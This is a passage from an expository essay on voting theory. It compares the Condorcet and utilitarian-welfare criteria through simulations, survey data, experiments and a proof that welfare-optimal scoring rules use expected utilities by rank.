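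Rescaling can change who the utilitarian winner is. In the uneven version, C became the utilitarian winner once C's two supporters had four times as much at stake as everyone else. Rescaling would make A the utilitarian winner again. Whether rescaling is right depends on whether utilities can be compared between people.

Whether utilities are rescaled matters even with two candidates. Suppose five voters prefer X to Y by 0.1 units each, and four prefer Y to X by 0.9 units each. A majority vote elects X, but Y has a higher total by 3.1 units. After rescaling, each voter has exactly 1 unit at stake, so X has the higher total. With two candidates, the majority winner always has the higher rescaled total, because that total is just the number of voters who prefer the candidate. The table above shows 81.6 percent for two candidates because Weber doesn't rescale, so a majority sometimes outvotes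 a minority with more at stake.

Spatial models have the same issue, although it is easier to overlook. If two candidates are on a line at −1 and 1, a voter at −3 is 2 units from one and 4 from the other, and so has 2 units at stake. A voter at 0.1 has only 0.2 units at stake. Unscaled distances therefore give the first voter ten times as much weight in the total, while rescaling gives them equal weight.

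Green-Armytage and colleagues apply range voting, in which voters rate the candidates and the highest sum wins, to thermometer ratings from Germany, with and without rescaling. With the original ratings, its utilitarian efficiency is 100 percent by definition, because the best candidate is defined as the one with the highest sum. If voters rescale their ratings first, which treats strong and weak opinions alike, efficiency drops to 95.5 percent. Borda treats them alike too, and also ignores where each voter places the middle candidate, yet its efficiency is 95.4 percent. So nearly all of Borda's shortfall in these data comes from treating strong and weak opinions alike rather than from ignoring the middle ratings.

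Rescaling does less harm when differences in scale are unrelated to which candidates people prefer, because the errors then tend to cancel out. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that in large populations with certain statistical regularities, even very noisy information about utilities is often enough to estimate the utilitarian ranking accurately. Rules such as the Borda count can then often find an optimal or nearly optimal candidate, but they would be less reliable if all the voters with a lot at stake favored the same candidate.

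### Simulations with sincere voters

In most published simulations with sincere voters, plurality scores lower than both Borda and approval voting on social welfare, and usually on Condorcet efficiency too.

Bordley's *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation* (1983) compared six election systems. According to Green-Armytage and colleagues, Bordley drew utilities from uniform distributions, as Weber had, but also used normal distributions and allowed voters' preferences to be correlated. He concluded that approval voting seemed a good choice for mass elections. His *A precise method for evaluating election schemes* (1985) refined the measures and made the estimates more precise. In the later paper, Borda came first in general circumstances, followed by Copeland's rule (which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins and losses), approval voting and what Bordley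 calls "Majority Rule".

In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) estimated the Condorcet efficiency and social-utility efficiency of seven systems. Accurate Democracy reprints figures for five candidates from Merrill's later book. In the "random society", utilities are independent draws. In the spatial columns below, each voter's positions on two political issues are somewhat correlated, and the candidates are spread either as widely as the voters or half as widely. Each cell gives Condorcet efficiency first and social-utility efficiency second, in percent.

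| Rule | Random society | Candidates spread as widely as voters | Candidates spread half as widely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 60 / 70 | 57 / 64 | 21 / −1 |
| Instant runoff | 88 / 82 | 78 / 88 | 34 / 40 |
| Approval voting | 67 / 90 | 74 / 96 | 73 / 96 |
| Borda | 85 / 95 | 86 / 98 | 84 / 97 |
| Black's rule | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 96 |
| Always the utilitarian winner | 78 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 80 / 100 |

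Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so its Condorcet efficiency is 100 percent by definition.

Plurality is last in every column on both criteria. It does worst when the candidates are more moderate than the voters, and is then no better than picking a winner at random. In that case, candidates near the centre split the votes of the many people around them, while a candidate at the edge gets the votes of a whole side of the electorate. Accurate Democracy also reprints results from a 1978 simulation by Chamberlin and Cohen with four closely spaced candidates. Plurality elected the candidate nearest the centre 23 percent of the time and the one furthest from it 38 percent of the time. Borda elected the nearest 81 percent of the time and almost never the furthest.

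Other rules do rank differently on the two criteria. In the random society, instant runoff is 21 points ahead of approval voting on Condorcet efficiency but 8 points behind it on welfare. A rule that always elected the utilitarian winner (last row) would have a lower Condorcet efficiency than Borda in all three columns.

In the random society, Merrill reports 70 percent for plurality and 95 percent for Borda, while Weber's formula gives 64.5 and 91.3 percent. One reason for the difference is that Merrill rescales each voter's utilities and Weber does not. Figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when the voters' rankings come from the same model.

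Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules, all with three candidates. Their largest source is the Politbarometer, a regular survey in which Germans rate politicians. They took 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 and made an election out of every possible trio of politicians in each one, for a total of 126,637. They made another 847 elections from American surveys, and simulated 30,000 for each of four mathematical models: impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions. The results for the German data include:

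| Rule | Utilitarian efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| A random voter's favourite wins | 51.8% |
| Negative plurality | 87.7% |
| Plurality | 90.3% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise plurality | 95.2% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% |
| Borda | 95.4% |

Most of the 54 rules have very similar scores, and plurality is one of the few poor performers. It elects the best candidate nine times out of ten, but misses that candidate about twice as often as Borda does. The researchers also calculated the average ratio of the winner's total utility to the best candidate's, but the results were too similar to these to justify reporting both.

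Plurality does not gain welfare by passing over Condorcet winners in these data. Forcing it to elect them, as in the fifth row, raises its utilitarian efficiency by almost 5 points. The same change lowers Borda's slightly, from 95.4 to 95.2 percent.

The number of elections makes these results look more certain than they are. A survey with 11 politicians yields 165 trios, but the same thousand or so people rated them all, so the elections are far from independent. Many of the trios would also never have faced each other in a real contest. It is more reassuring that in all six sources, the utilitarian efficiency of scoring rules rises and then falls as the points for second place increase. Plurality, which gives no points for second place, is at one of the low ends.

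### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies test more voting rules on more varied electorates. Holliday and Pacuit's 2025 study compared 36 voting methods in a spatial model. Expected social utility was highest under Borda and under the Condorcet methods, which always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. It was significantly lower under plurality and instant runoff.

Mukherjee (2026), in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, places sincere voters and candidates in a square with sides of length 1, and measures how far the winner is from the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. This distance only approximates welfare, because the candidate nearest that point does not always have the smallest total distance to the voters. In a polarised electorate with two clusters, plurality's winner is 0.232 from the point, compared with 0.028 for the best of the standard systems. Approval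 voting also fails there, because the larger cluster gives its own candidates enough approvals to win. In an electorate with one dominant party, plurality does about as well as Borda, at roughly 0.096.

*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting both criteria for a realistic electorate. The researchers used American survey data to simulate more than half a million Senate elections under eight rules, varying polarisation, the type of primary and the number of candidates. They checked how often each rule elected candidates whom a majority preferred, and how centrist and representative the winners were, which is related to total utility but not the same. Plurality and instant runoff ranked at the bottom on every measure. The model does not include strategic voters or candidates, which the researchers list among possible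 extensions.

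## Why the two criteria disagree and which should count

With two candidates, one inequality decides whether the winner of a majority vote also has the higher total utility. Suppose *a* voters prefer A to B, by *p* units on average, and *b* voters prefer B to A, by *q* units on average. Electing A instead of B brings the first group *ap* units and costs the second group *bq*, so A has the higher total exactly when

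*ap* > *bq*.

A majority vote compares only *a* with *b*, the numbers of voters who prefer A and B. In the uneven version of the nine-voter election, four voters prefer A by 9 units each and five prefer B by 1 unit each, so A leads 36 to 5 in total units even though B has the majority. In the even version, each voter prefers their candidate by 5 units, so B leads 25 to 20 and wins on both criteria.

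If the two sides care equally on average, *p* equals *q* and the criteria agree. They can disagree only when the minority cares more per person, and a larger majority requires a larger difference. The minority must care more than 1.25 times as much against a 5-to-4 majority, more than 1.5 times as much against a 60 percent majority, and more than nine times as much against a 90 percent majority.

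With more candidates, the same test applies to each pair, and a Condorcet winner who passes it against every rival is also the utilitarian winner. A Condorcet winner always passes if every voter gives each candidate a utility of either 0 or 1, because all voters who prefer one candidate to another then do so by the same amount. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) includes a lemma that, with such utilities, a candidate wins or ties every head-to-head contest exactly when no other candidate has a higher total utility.

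Suppose all nine voters value their middle candidate at 0. C's two supporters then have no preference between A and B, so A beats B by 4 to 3, and A also has the highest total. But if C's supporters like B even a thousandth of a unit more than A, their votes count in full and B wins by 5 to 4, although the totals hardly change.

### The median voter and the mean voter

In a one-dimensional spatial model, whether the two criteria agree depends on how voters are distributed and how fast utility falls with distance. If a candidate moves slightly to the right, every voter to the right is closer by that amount and every voter to the left is further away by the same amount. The move therefore reduces total distance as long as more voters are on the right, so total distance is smallest at the median, where equal numbers are on each side. With squared distance, the same move affects each voter in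 proportion to how far away they are, so the total is smallest at the mean.

In an example with nine voters at positions 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 and 11, the median is 2, but the few voters far to the right raise the mean to 4. Candidate P is at the median and Q is at the mean.

| | P, at 2 | Q, at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | 5 | 4 |
| Total distance | 30 | 32 |
| Total squared distance | 180 | 144 |

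P wins the vote. P is also the utilitarian winner if utility is the negative of distance, as in the spatial simulations by Green-Armytage and colleagues. If utility is the negative of squared distance, the utilitarian winner is Q. Squaring makes going from 9 to 10 units away lower a voter's utility 19 times as much as going from 0 to 1, so the voters at the far end matter more.

The criteria can disagree even under plain distance if no candidate stands at the median. With candidates at 0 and 5, the one at 0 wins by 5 to 4, but the voters' total distance from that candidate is 36, compared with 35 from the other. In a symmetric electorate the median and the mean coincide, and the candidate nearest that point is both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner under either measure. Simulations that place voters on a bell curve therefore build in a good deal of agreement between the criteria.

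### How often the two winners coincide

The two criteria agree less often when utilities are independent and random, even in huge electorates. Suppose there are two candidates and each utility is a uniform draw between 0 and 1. The correlation between the majority margin and the margin in total utility is √(2/3), or about 0.816. In a large electorate, two margins with this correlation favour the same candidate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.816)/π, or 80.4 percent. Adding voters doesn't raise this figure, because neither candidate has a real advantage and both margins vary randomly around zero. Similarly, in Merrill's five-candidate simulations, a rule that always elected the utilitarian winner chose the Condorcet winner in 78 to 83 percent of the elections that had one.

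The two criteria agree much more in the German survey ratings. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the plurality winner otherwise, had a utilitarian efficiency of 95.2 percent. So the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner could have differed in fewer than one in twenty of those three-candidate elections.

Pivato (2015), in *Condorcet meets Bentham*, gives a condition that guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. He shows that large electorates satisfy it with very high probability if certain plausible random processes generate the voters' utilities. For two candidates, the condition is that the median and the mean of the voters' utility differences have the same sign. The sign of the median determines who wins the vote, and the sign of the mean determines who has the higher total utility. In the uneven version, A's utility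 minus B's is 9 for four voters and −1 for five, so the median is −1 and the mean is about 3.4, and B wins the vote although A has the higher total.

A large electorate makes the two criteria likely to agree when one candidate has a real advantage. If we add 0.01 to everyone's utility for A in the random model above, A's expected vote share rises only to 51 percent. But with a million voters, random variation in the share is about a twentieth of a percentage point, so A is practically certain to win both the vote and the comparison of totals. If preference intensities are lopsided, the criteria can still disagree however many voters there are. A million copies of the uneven version would still have a majority for B and a much higher total for A.

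Pivato called agreement between the criteria a mild assumption. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, is more cautious, and shows that without that assumption little can be inferred about total utility from a vote. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone has 0.7 under the present policy, and 60 percent vote for a new one. Its supporters would get between 0.7 and 1, and its opponents between 0 and 0.7, so average utility under the new policy could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88. Keeping the old policy could forgo a gain of up to 0.18 per person, while adopting the new one could reduce average utility by up to 0.28. A planner who wants to limit the largest possible mistake should therefore keep the old policy. Manski proves that such a planner should adopt a proposal only if its vote share exceeds the average utility of the status quo.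 If that average were 0.4, for example, a 45 percent vote would be enough.

Manski assumes that everybody votes. He also quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that elections do reflect how strongly people feel, because people who care less are less likely to vote. If two of B's five lukewarm supporters in the uneven version stayed at home, A would win the head-to-head vote by 4 to 3. But Ely's mechanism only works if people stay at home out of indifference, and not because of illness, work or distance from the polling station.

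### The case for the Condorcet winner

The Condorcet criterion gives every voter equal weight, however strongly they feel. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two alternatives that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and always responds in the right direction when a voter changes their mind. Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that nearly all common rules, including plurality and Borda, reduce to majority rule when there are two candidates. A defender of Condorcet can argue that the criterion keeps applying majority rule to each pair of candidates when a third enters.

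The criterion also needs no utilities, so nobody can gain by exaggerating theirs. Suppose the nine voters in the uneven version rate the candidates from 0 to 10 and the highest sum wins. With honest ratings, A beats B by 67 to 36. If B's five supporters each report 10 for B and 0 for A, B wins by 54 to 40. If A's supporters exaggerate too, the result is 50 to 40, which is ten times the 5 to 4 majority vote. More generally, Maskin points out that rules based on utilities reward misreporting even with two alternatives, whereas a majority vote does not. The incentive to misreport depends on how much of the ballot the rule uses. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) argues that adding up ratings is more open to insincere voting than comparing median ratings, because the sum uses data that the median ignores.

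The risk that voters will exaggerate is a serious objection to ballots that ask for utilities. It is a much weaker objection to using total utility to evaluate rules in a simulation or a laboratory, where the researcher sets the utilities and the voters may still cast plurality or Borda ballots.

A different defence treats votes as judgements about which candidate is best. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large majority is almost certainly right about two alternatives if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. This supports majority voting without appealing to the voters' own benefit, but it applies only if there is a correct answer.

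### The case for total welfare

The usual argument for welfare starts with a minority that has much more at stake. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, describes the classical utilitarian view that if a majority slightly prefers one candidate and a minority strongly prefers another, it may be better to elect the minority's candidate. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the nine voters in the uneven version would gain an average of 31/9, or about 3.4 units, from electing A instead of B. It is hard to see why the vote count should make that person want B.

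The argument is weaker if the same people always lose. Four voters with strong feelings about everything could repeatedly override the other five, whose small losses would add up. Majority voting has a similar problem, since a fixed majority of five can win every time, however little its members care.

Baharad and Nitzan (2010), in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*, observe that plurality and the Condorcet methods share this problem. Under all of them, a majority that agrees on its favourite always elects it, whatever the minority prefers. The Borda count can prevent that. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A has a majority of first places, but Borda elects B by 7 points to 6. Nobody ranks B last, while two of the five voters rank A last. The drawback, as Baharad and Nitzan say, is that this departs from majority rule.

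The welfare criterion also applies when there is no Condorcet winner. In the real rankings from *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, 8 percent of elections have no Condorcet winner but have a candidate who loses no contest and ties at least one. In another 6 percent, every candidate loses to at least one other, so the Condorcet criterion offers no guidance at all.

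Lehtinen argues that when the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner differ, the utilitarian winner ought to win. He says that voters already act on the intensity of their preferences, for example when they decide whether to desert a favourite who has little chance, so it would be odd to deny that intensity also matters when we evaluate the result. But a voter can weigh their own strong and weak preferences without accepting that a neighbour's strong preference should outweigh theirs, because that further claim requires comparing utilities between people.

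### Comparing one voter's utility with another's

If someone claims to prefer X to Y, we can test the claim by offering them the choice. Maskin points out that no similar experiment is known for the strength of a preference. The closest is to offer lotteries and see what risks a person accepts, but attitude to risk is not the same as strength of preference. Lotteries also give each person a separate scale, so we can't use them to determine whether a 10 on one voter's scale equals a 10 on another's.

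Lehtinen compares strategic with sincere voting in simulated elections, and he tested whether his results depend on the scale of voters' utilities. He stretched the utilities of some groups of voters and shrank those of others, while keeping each voter's ranking, the relative position of each voter's middle candidate, and the average utility the same. In one set of simulations, this gave more weight to voters who tended to like their second choice a lot, and in another it gave them less. Utilitarian efficiency changed, but strategic voting remained beneficial on the whole.

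This is useful evidence about strategic voting, but it does not prove that utilities are comparable. Lehtinen held fixed everything that determines how people vote, so changing the scale affected only how the winners were assessed. He tried a few alternative scales, and a critic who thinks all interpersonal comparisons are meaningless will object to every one. He also limits how far voters' scales can differ, so that nobody counts a hundred times as much as somebody else. He defends this limit by appeal to "one person, one vote", a moral premise closely related to the one behind the Condorcet criterion.

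Rough comparisons of people's scales may still be enough when the margin is large. In the uneven version, A stays ahead of B unless B's supporters have more than 7.2 times as much at stake, relative to A's, as the table assumes. The even version needs a much more precise comparison, because the ranking of A and B reverses once A's supporters count for more than 1.25 times as much as B's.

In a large electorate, unknown scales may also average out. Pivato's *Statistical utilitarianism* assumes that each voter's true utility is a measured one multiplied by an unknown factor. The factors average 1, are independent of each other and have a variance of at most *v*. The measurements also contain independent random errors with variance at most *e*, and the average squared utility is below *M*². To elect someone whose average utility is within *d* of the best possible, with a chance of failure below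 *f*, it is enough to have

8(*M*²*v* + *e*) / (*fd*²)

voters. In Pivato's example, with *M* = 5, *v* = 1, *e* = 5, *d* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01, the answer is 600,000. That is a small number for a national election. But if the unknown factors follow voters' preferences, a larger electorate only repeats the error.

### Inferring intensity from rankings

In defending the Borda count, Maskin tries to take account of how strongly voters hold their preferences without asking them for utilities. Suppose 45 voters rank X, Z, Y and 55 rank Y, X, Z. The Borda scores are 145 for X, 110 for Y and 45 for Z. If the 45 move Z to the bottom, Y has 155 points, X still has 145 and Z has none. The Borda winner has changed from X to Y, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of X and Y may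 depend only on how each voter ranks those two.

Maskin argues that Z's position is evidence of how large the gap is between a voter's utilities for X and Y. Suppose an observer has no advance information to tell the candidates apart, and the voter's three utilities are *r*, *t* and *s*, from highest to lowest. The gap between X and Y is *r* − *s* if the voter ranks Z between them, but only *r* − *t* if Z is below both. So the expected gap is larger when Z is in between. For three uniform draws between 0 and 1, it is 1/2 instead of 1/4.

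He therefore relaxes Arrow's condition so that the group's ranking of two candidates may also depend on how many others each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both this relaxed condition and some mild conditions that nearly all familiar rules meet.

Plurality violates even the relaxed condition. In Maskin's example, 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, but if the last group moves Rubio from first to last, Kasich wins with 60 percent. Those voters never placed Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so on Maskin's reasoning they have revealed nothing new about how strongly they prefer Kasich to Trump.

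In the nine-voter election, no voter ranks C between A and B, so the Borda count treats all nine preferences between A and B as equally strong and follows the 5-to-4 majority. This is correct in the even version, but in the uneven version it ignores the difference between a preference of 9 units and a preference of 1 unit.

Adding a candidate can change the inference for no good reason. Suppose D enters the race and all nine voters rank D directly below A. The Borda scores become 20 for A, 17 for B, 11 for D and 6 for C. A now wins because A's four supporters rank D between A and B, which doubles the points by which they favour A over B. Total utility goes up in the uneven version and down in the even one, but D's arrival gives us no evidence about which version we are in. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) quotes Condorcet's 1788 complaint that Borda's method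 "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments".

### Saari against Risse

Donald Saari defends the Borda count by arguing that certain groups of ballots should cancel out to a tie. The critical web page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements* quotes Dana Mackenzie's summary of the argument from SIAM News in 2000. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, one might expect a tie because the rankings are exact opposites. Pairwise voting gives a tie, but plurality gives A and C a vote each and B none. If three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each candidate has one first, one second and one last place. Scoring rules give a tie, but pairwise voting gives a cycle. According to Saari, only the Borda count gives a tie in both cases.

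Both kinds of cancellation can change the winner in the nine-voter election. If two voters with the ranking A, B, C leave along with two who have the opposite ranking, the plurality winner changes from A to B, by 3 votes to 2. If six voters who form two complete cycles join instead, A beats B by 8 to 7 and C by 9 to 6. The Condorcet winner then changes from B to A, even though the new voters as a group treat all three candidates alike. The Borda count elects B by one point in all three cases.

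Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, denies that such arguments should convert a supporter of Condorcet. He defends a version of majority rule that chooses the complete ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, so it gives a result even when there is a cycle. He says Saari's argument applies only to the simpler rule that builds a ranking from the separate pairwise winners. In the fifteen-voter electorate just described, Risse's rule also puts A first, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with 28 pairwise votes and B, A, C with 27. But someone who regards pairwise votes as the relevant evidence can reply that the six newcomers favoured A over B by 4 to 2, and see no reason to cancel their votes.

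The Stanford encyclopedia lists Risse as a defender of Condorcet, but in this article he claims that neither side can defeat the other. Condorcet's rule finds the ranking with the most support in pairwise votes, while Borda's finds the candidates with the most support across rankings. Each also has a version of the jury theorem. In Borda's version, if voters are only slightly better than chance at comparing two candidates, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best. Risse concludes that both methods are reasonable, and that some people who lose would have won under an equally reasonable rule.

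Saari (2006) complains in *Which is better* that Risse's use of "reasonable" lacks substance. He also gives his own version of Borda's objection to plurality, in which nearly two thirds of the voters rank the plurality winner last.

I find Risse more persuasive on the narrow point, because Saari's symmetries concern rankings, and utilities need not share them. In the even version, a voter who ranks A, B, C and one who ranks C, B, A have combined utilities of 10 for each option, so they cancel out. In the uneven version, their combined utilities are 10 for A, 2 for B and 10 for C. Treating that as a tie would be a mistake on welfare, and plurality is closer to the truth because it gives A and C one vote each and B none.

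### Majorities and intensities on one scale

In 2024, Nitzan and Nitzan tried to measure how much is lost by following each rule when a scoring rule and majority rule disagree about two candidates. The loss from following the majority is the other candidate's lead in points, divided by that candidate's points. The loss from following the scoring rule is the majority's lead in votes, divided by the majority's votes. In the nine-voter election, plurality puts A ahead of B by 4 to 3, while the majority prefers B by 5 to 4. The loss is 1/4 from following the majority and 1/5 from following plurality, so plurality does better on this measure.

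Nitzan and Nitzan simulated 100,000 elections for each combination of three to ten candidates and various odd numbers of voters, up to 10,001. Majority rule had the lower cost more often than Borda in every combination. With three candidates and 51 voters, it had the lower cost in 59 percent of the elections where the two rules disagreed. Plurality had the lower cost more often than majority rule, in at least 56 percent of the elections where those two disagreed. Nitzan and Nitzan warn that we cannot conclude that plurality is better than Borda, because the measures do not compare two scoring rules with each other.

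Their results provide little support for plurality on welfare, because they measure "intensity" by the rule's own points. The nine-voter election has the same costs in both versions, although plurality's choice gains 31 units in one and loses 5 in the other. The costs also depend on the arbitrary number of points given for last place. In an example with three voters and four candidates, one candidate leads another by 3 Borda points to 2, so the cost of following the majority is 1/3. If every place earned one more point, so that last place earned 1 instead of 0, the scores would be 6 and 5 and the cost would fall to 1/6, although no election result would change.

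### What people choose for others

Ambuehl and Bernheim asked 405 students in Zurich to make decisions for groups of five online workers, each paid $15 to do one of five tasks, such as labelling images or transcribing audio. The students saw how each worker ranked three options, which were different ways of assigning the tasks. The options appeared as abstract symbols, so the students could not substitute their own opinions of the tasks. One student in four was matched with a real group, without knowing which of the decisions would count.

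The researchers used 17 sets of rankings that distinguish between voting rules. In one, two workers rank A, B, C and three rank C, B, A. A majority ranks C first, and C also has the highest Borda score, with 6 points to B's 5 and A's 4. Yet 61 percent of the students chose B, whom every worker ranks second. A scoring rule picks B only if it gives a second place more than 60 percent of the points it gives a first.

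The researchers matched each student to the rule that best fitted all 17 of the student's choices. More than 60 percent fitted scoring rules that give a second place more than half the value of a first. Fewer than 5 percent fitted the Condorcet rule, or 10.6 percent if we include every method that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. About 1 percent fitted plurality. The fit was good, with 42 percent of the students matching their assigned rule in every choice. Results were similar for samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden, who chose which charities would receive a donation.

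The students apparently tried to infer intensity from the rankings. When an option became unavailable, their choices among the others stayed consistent if it still appeared in the rankings, but many changed if it was removed from the rankings too. Their beliefs about how much pay workers would want for a first-, second- or third-ranked task also partly explained their choices. Some students may have wanted to spare people their worst outcome rather than maximise the total.

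Sertel and Kara, in *Selecting a Social Choice Rule*, found a similar dislike of plurality among 288 students at Bogazici University in Istanbul. The questions were hypothetical, and each set of rankings had seven voters and four candidates. Four rules each picked a different winner, so a student's answer pointed to one of them:

| Rule | Share of 1,090 valid answers |
| --- | --- |
| Borda | 44.8% |
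| Majoritarian compromise | 42.9% |
| Plurality | 10.3% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 2.0% |

Majoritarian compromise elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first. If there is none, it counts first and second places together, and continues down the ballot until a candidate has a majority. When the students were asked which candidate the group should especially avoid, they named the plurality winner in 39 percent of cases and the Borda winner in 3.4 percent. But none of the rankings had a Condorcet winner, so the experiment could not test support for Condorcet's criterion. Many of those who picked the Borda winner also gave reasons that pointed to a different compromise rule.

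Specialists also view plurality unfavorably, but they support Borda less than the students did. At a workshop in 2010, 22 voting theorists used approval voting to choose among 18 rules for electing a town's mayor. Laslier reports that 15 approved of approval voting, 9 of Copeland's rule (a Condorcet method), 4 of Borda and none of plurality. Only two approved of adding up ratings, the rule that comes closest to having voters report their utilities.

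## Which points for each rank maximise expected welfare

Scoring rules differ in how many points they give for a second place. Plurality gives none, and the Borda count with three candidates gives half as many as for a first place. To maximise total utility, a natural choice is to give each rank points equal to the average utility that voters get from the candidate they put there. Under two assumptions about the electorate, no other way of using the rankings, including the Condorcet methods, brings higher total utility on average.

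The first assumption is that voters' utilities are independent and follow the same distribution. The second is that swapping any two candidates' names leaves this distribution unchanged. Together, these assumptions make every ranking equally likely, as in the impartial culture model, but the model here also includes voters' utilities.

### The theorem and its proof

A voter's first choice has expected utility *e*₁, the second choice *e*₂, and so on. The theorem is that expected total utility is highest under the scoring rule that gives *e*₁ points for a first place, *e*₂ for a second, and so on down the ballot. The proof has five steps.

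1. Take one voter and sort their utilities from highest to lowest, ignoring which candidate each belongs to. Since the distribution treats candidates alike, every way of matching these sorted utilities to candidates is equally likely. The voter's ranking therefore reveals which candidate got the highest utility and which the second highest, but nothing about how large those utilities are.
2. So if the voter ranks A in place *k*, the voter's expected utility from A is *e*ₖ, whoever A is and whoever fills the other places.
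3. Since voters are independent, everybody else's ballots add no information about this voter's utilities, and the figure is still *e*ₖ.
4. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Given all the ballots, A's expected total utility is therefore one *e*ₖ for each voter, which is A's score under the rule in the theorem.
5. Whatever the ballots turn out to be, that rule elects the candidate with the highest expected total. A rule that does so for every possible set of ballots also does best on average.

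Nothing in the argument depends on the number of voters or candidates.

Weber (1978) gave an early version of the theorem in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, showing that with uniform utilities Borda is the best scoring rule as the electorate grows. Weber calls Borda "markedly more effective" than plurality. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, proved the theorem for every number of voters and against every rule that uses rankings, assuming that all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, also allow one voter's utilities to be correlated, as they would be if some people like politicians in general and others like none of them. Their proof is less direct. They show, among other things, that if two groups of voters would each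 elect X under the best rule, the combined group would too, because expected totals add up. A theorem by Peyton Young then implies that the rule must be a scoring rule. The five steps above are closer to the direct proofs by Apesteguia and colleagues and by Armstrong and Mattei. Armstrong and Mattei extended the result to other definitions of welfare in October 2026.

### Three candidates

Adding the same number to the points for every rank, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the winner. With three candidates we can therefore rescale the best points to 1, *w* and 0, where

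*w* = (*e*₂ − *e*₃) / (*e*₁ − *e*₃).

Plurality is the best rule if *w* is 0, and Borda is if *w* is 1/2. Here are three distributions, with each utility an independent draw:

| Utilities | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | *w* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1/2 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.833 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| Pareto with exponent 3 | 2.025 | 1.350 | 1.125 | 1/4 |

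Three uniform draws divide the interval into four gaps of equal expected length, which is why the first row is evenly spaced. Exponential utilities are mostly low, with a few high ones. The expected gap between the two best of three draws is 1, but between the second and the third it is only 1/2, so *w* is (1/2)/(3/2). Pareto utilities start at 1 and have a longer tail, in which a few values are very large, and a smaller exponent makes the tail heavier. For a Pareto distribution with exponent *a* above 1,

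*w* = (1 − 1/*a*) / (3 − 1/*a*).

This approaches 1/3 when *a* is large and 0 as *a* falls towards 1.

Apesteguia and colleagues prove a general result that explains these figures. If low utilities are more common than high ones throughout the range, the best points fall most steeply near the top of the ballot, as plurality's do. Voters then tend to rate several candidates low and close together, so the order of those candidates matters little. If high utilities are more common, the best points are closer to those of negative plurality, which separates only the last-placed candidate from the rest.

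Borda can still be better than plurality when the best points lean towards plurality. If the density of utilities falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at 1, the best *w* is 3/7, which is much closer to Borda's 1/2 than to plurality's 0. With three candidates, any symmetric distribution gives exactly 1/2. With more candidates, the best points can differ from Borda's even when the distribution is symmetric. In an example with nine candidates, Apesteguia and colleagues find that the best points have bigger steps at both ends of the ballot when utilities are bunched in the middle, and bigger steps in the middle of the ballot when utilities are polarised.

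In the nine-voter election, the lead passes from A to B when a second place becomes worth more than a third as much as a first. If utilities are uniform, the expected totals given the nine rankings are 5 for A and 5.25 for B. If utilities are exponential, both totals are 10.5. If they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, A leads by 14.4 to 14.175.

The best candidate for expected welfare therefore depends on the distribution of utilities, while the Condorcet winner does not. In this model, no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner either. When the six extra voters, who form two complete cycles, join the nine, the Condorcet winner changes from B to A, but each candidate gains the same number of points whatever *w* is. A scoring rule with *w* below 1/3 elects A both times, and one with *w* above 1/3 elects B both times, so each misses the Condorcet winner once. Saari's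 argument that a cycle of ballots should cancel out is correct here for every *w*. His companion argument about two opposite rankings works only if *w* is 1/2, since the pair gives 1 point to each of the two end candidates and 2*w* to the middle one.

### When plurality overtakes Borda

If *w* is exactly 0 or 1/2, the theorem settles which rule is better. For values in between, we need to know how much welfare a rule loses by using the wrong points, and for large electorates we can calculate this ourselves.

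Suppose a rule gives 1, *s* and 0 points for first, second and third place, when the best points are 1, *w* and 0. Each candidate has a score under the rule and a score under the best points, which measures expected total utility. Both scores are sums over many independent ballots, so they follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve for several quantities at once. If a candidate's score under the rule is *k* standard deviations above average, their expected score under the best points is *rk* standard deviations above average, where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. This correlation equals the correlation between the two lists of points.

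The rule elects whoever has the highest score of the first kind. Measured in standard deviations, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is the same for every scoring rule in a large electorate. Therefore

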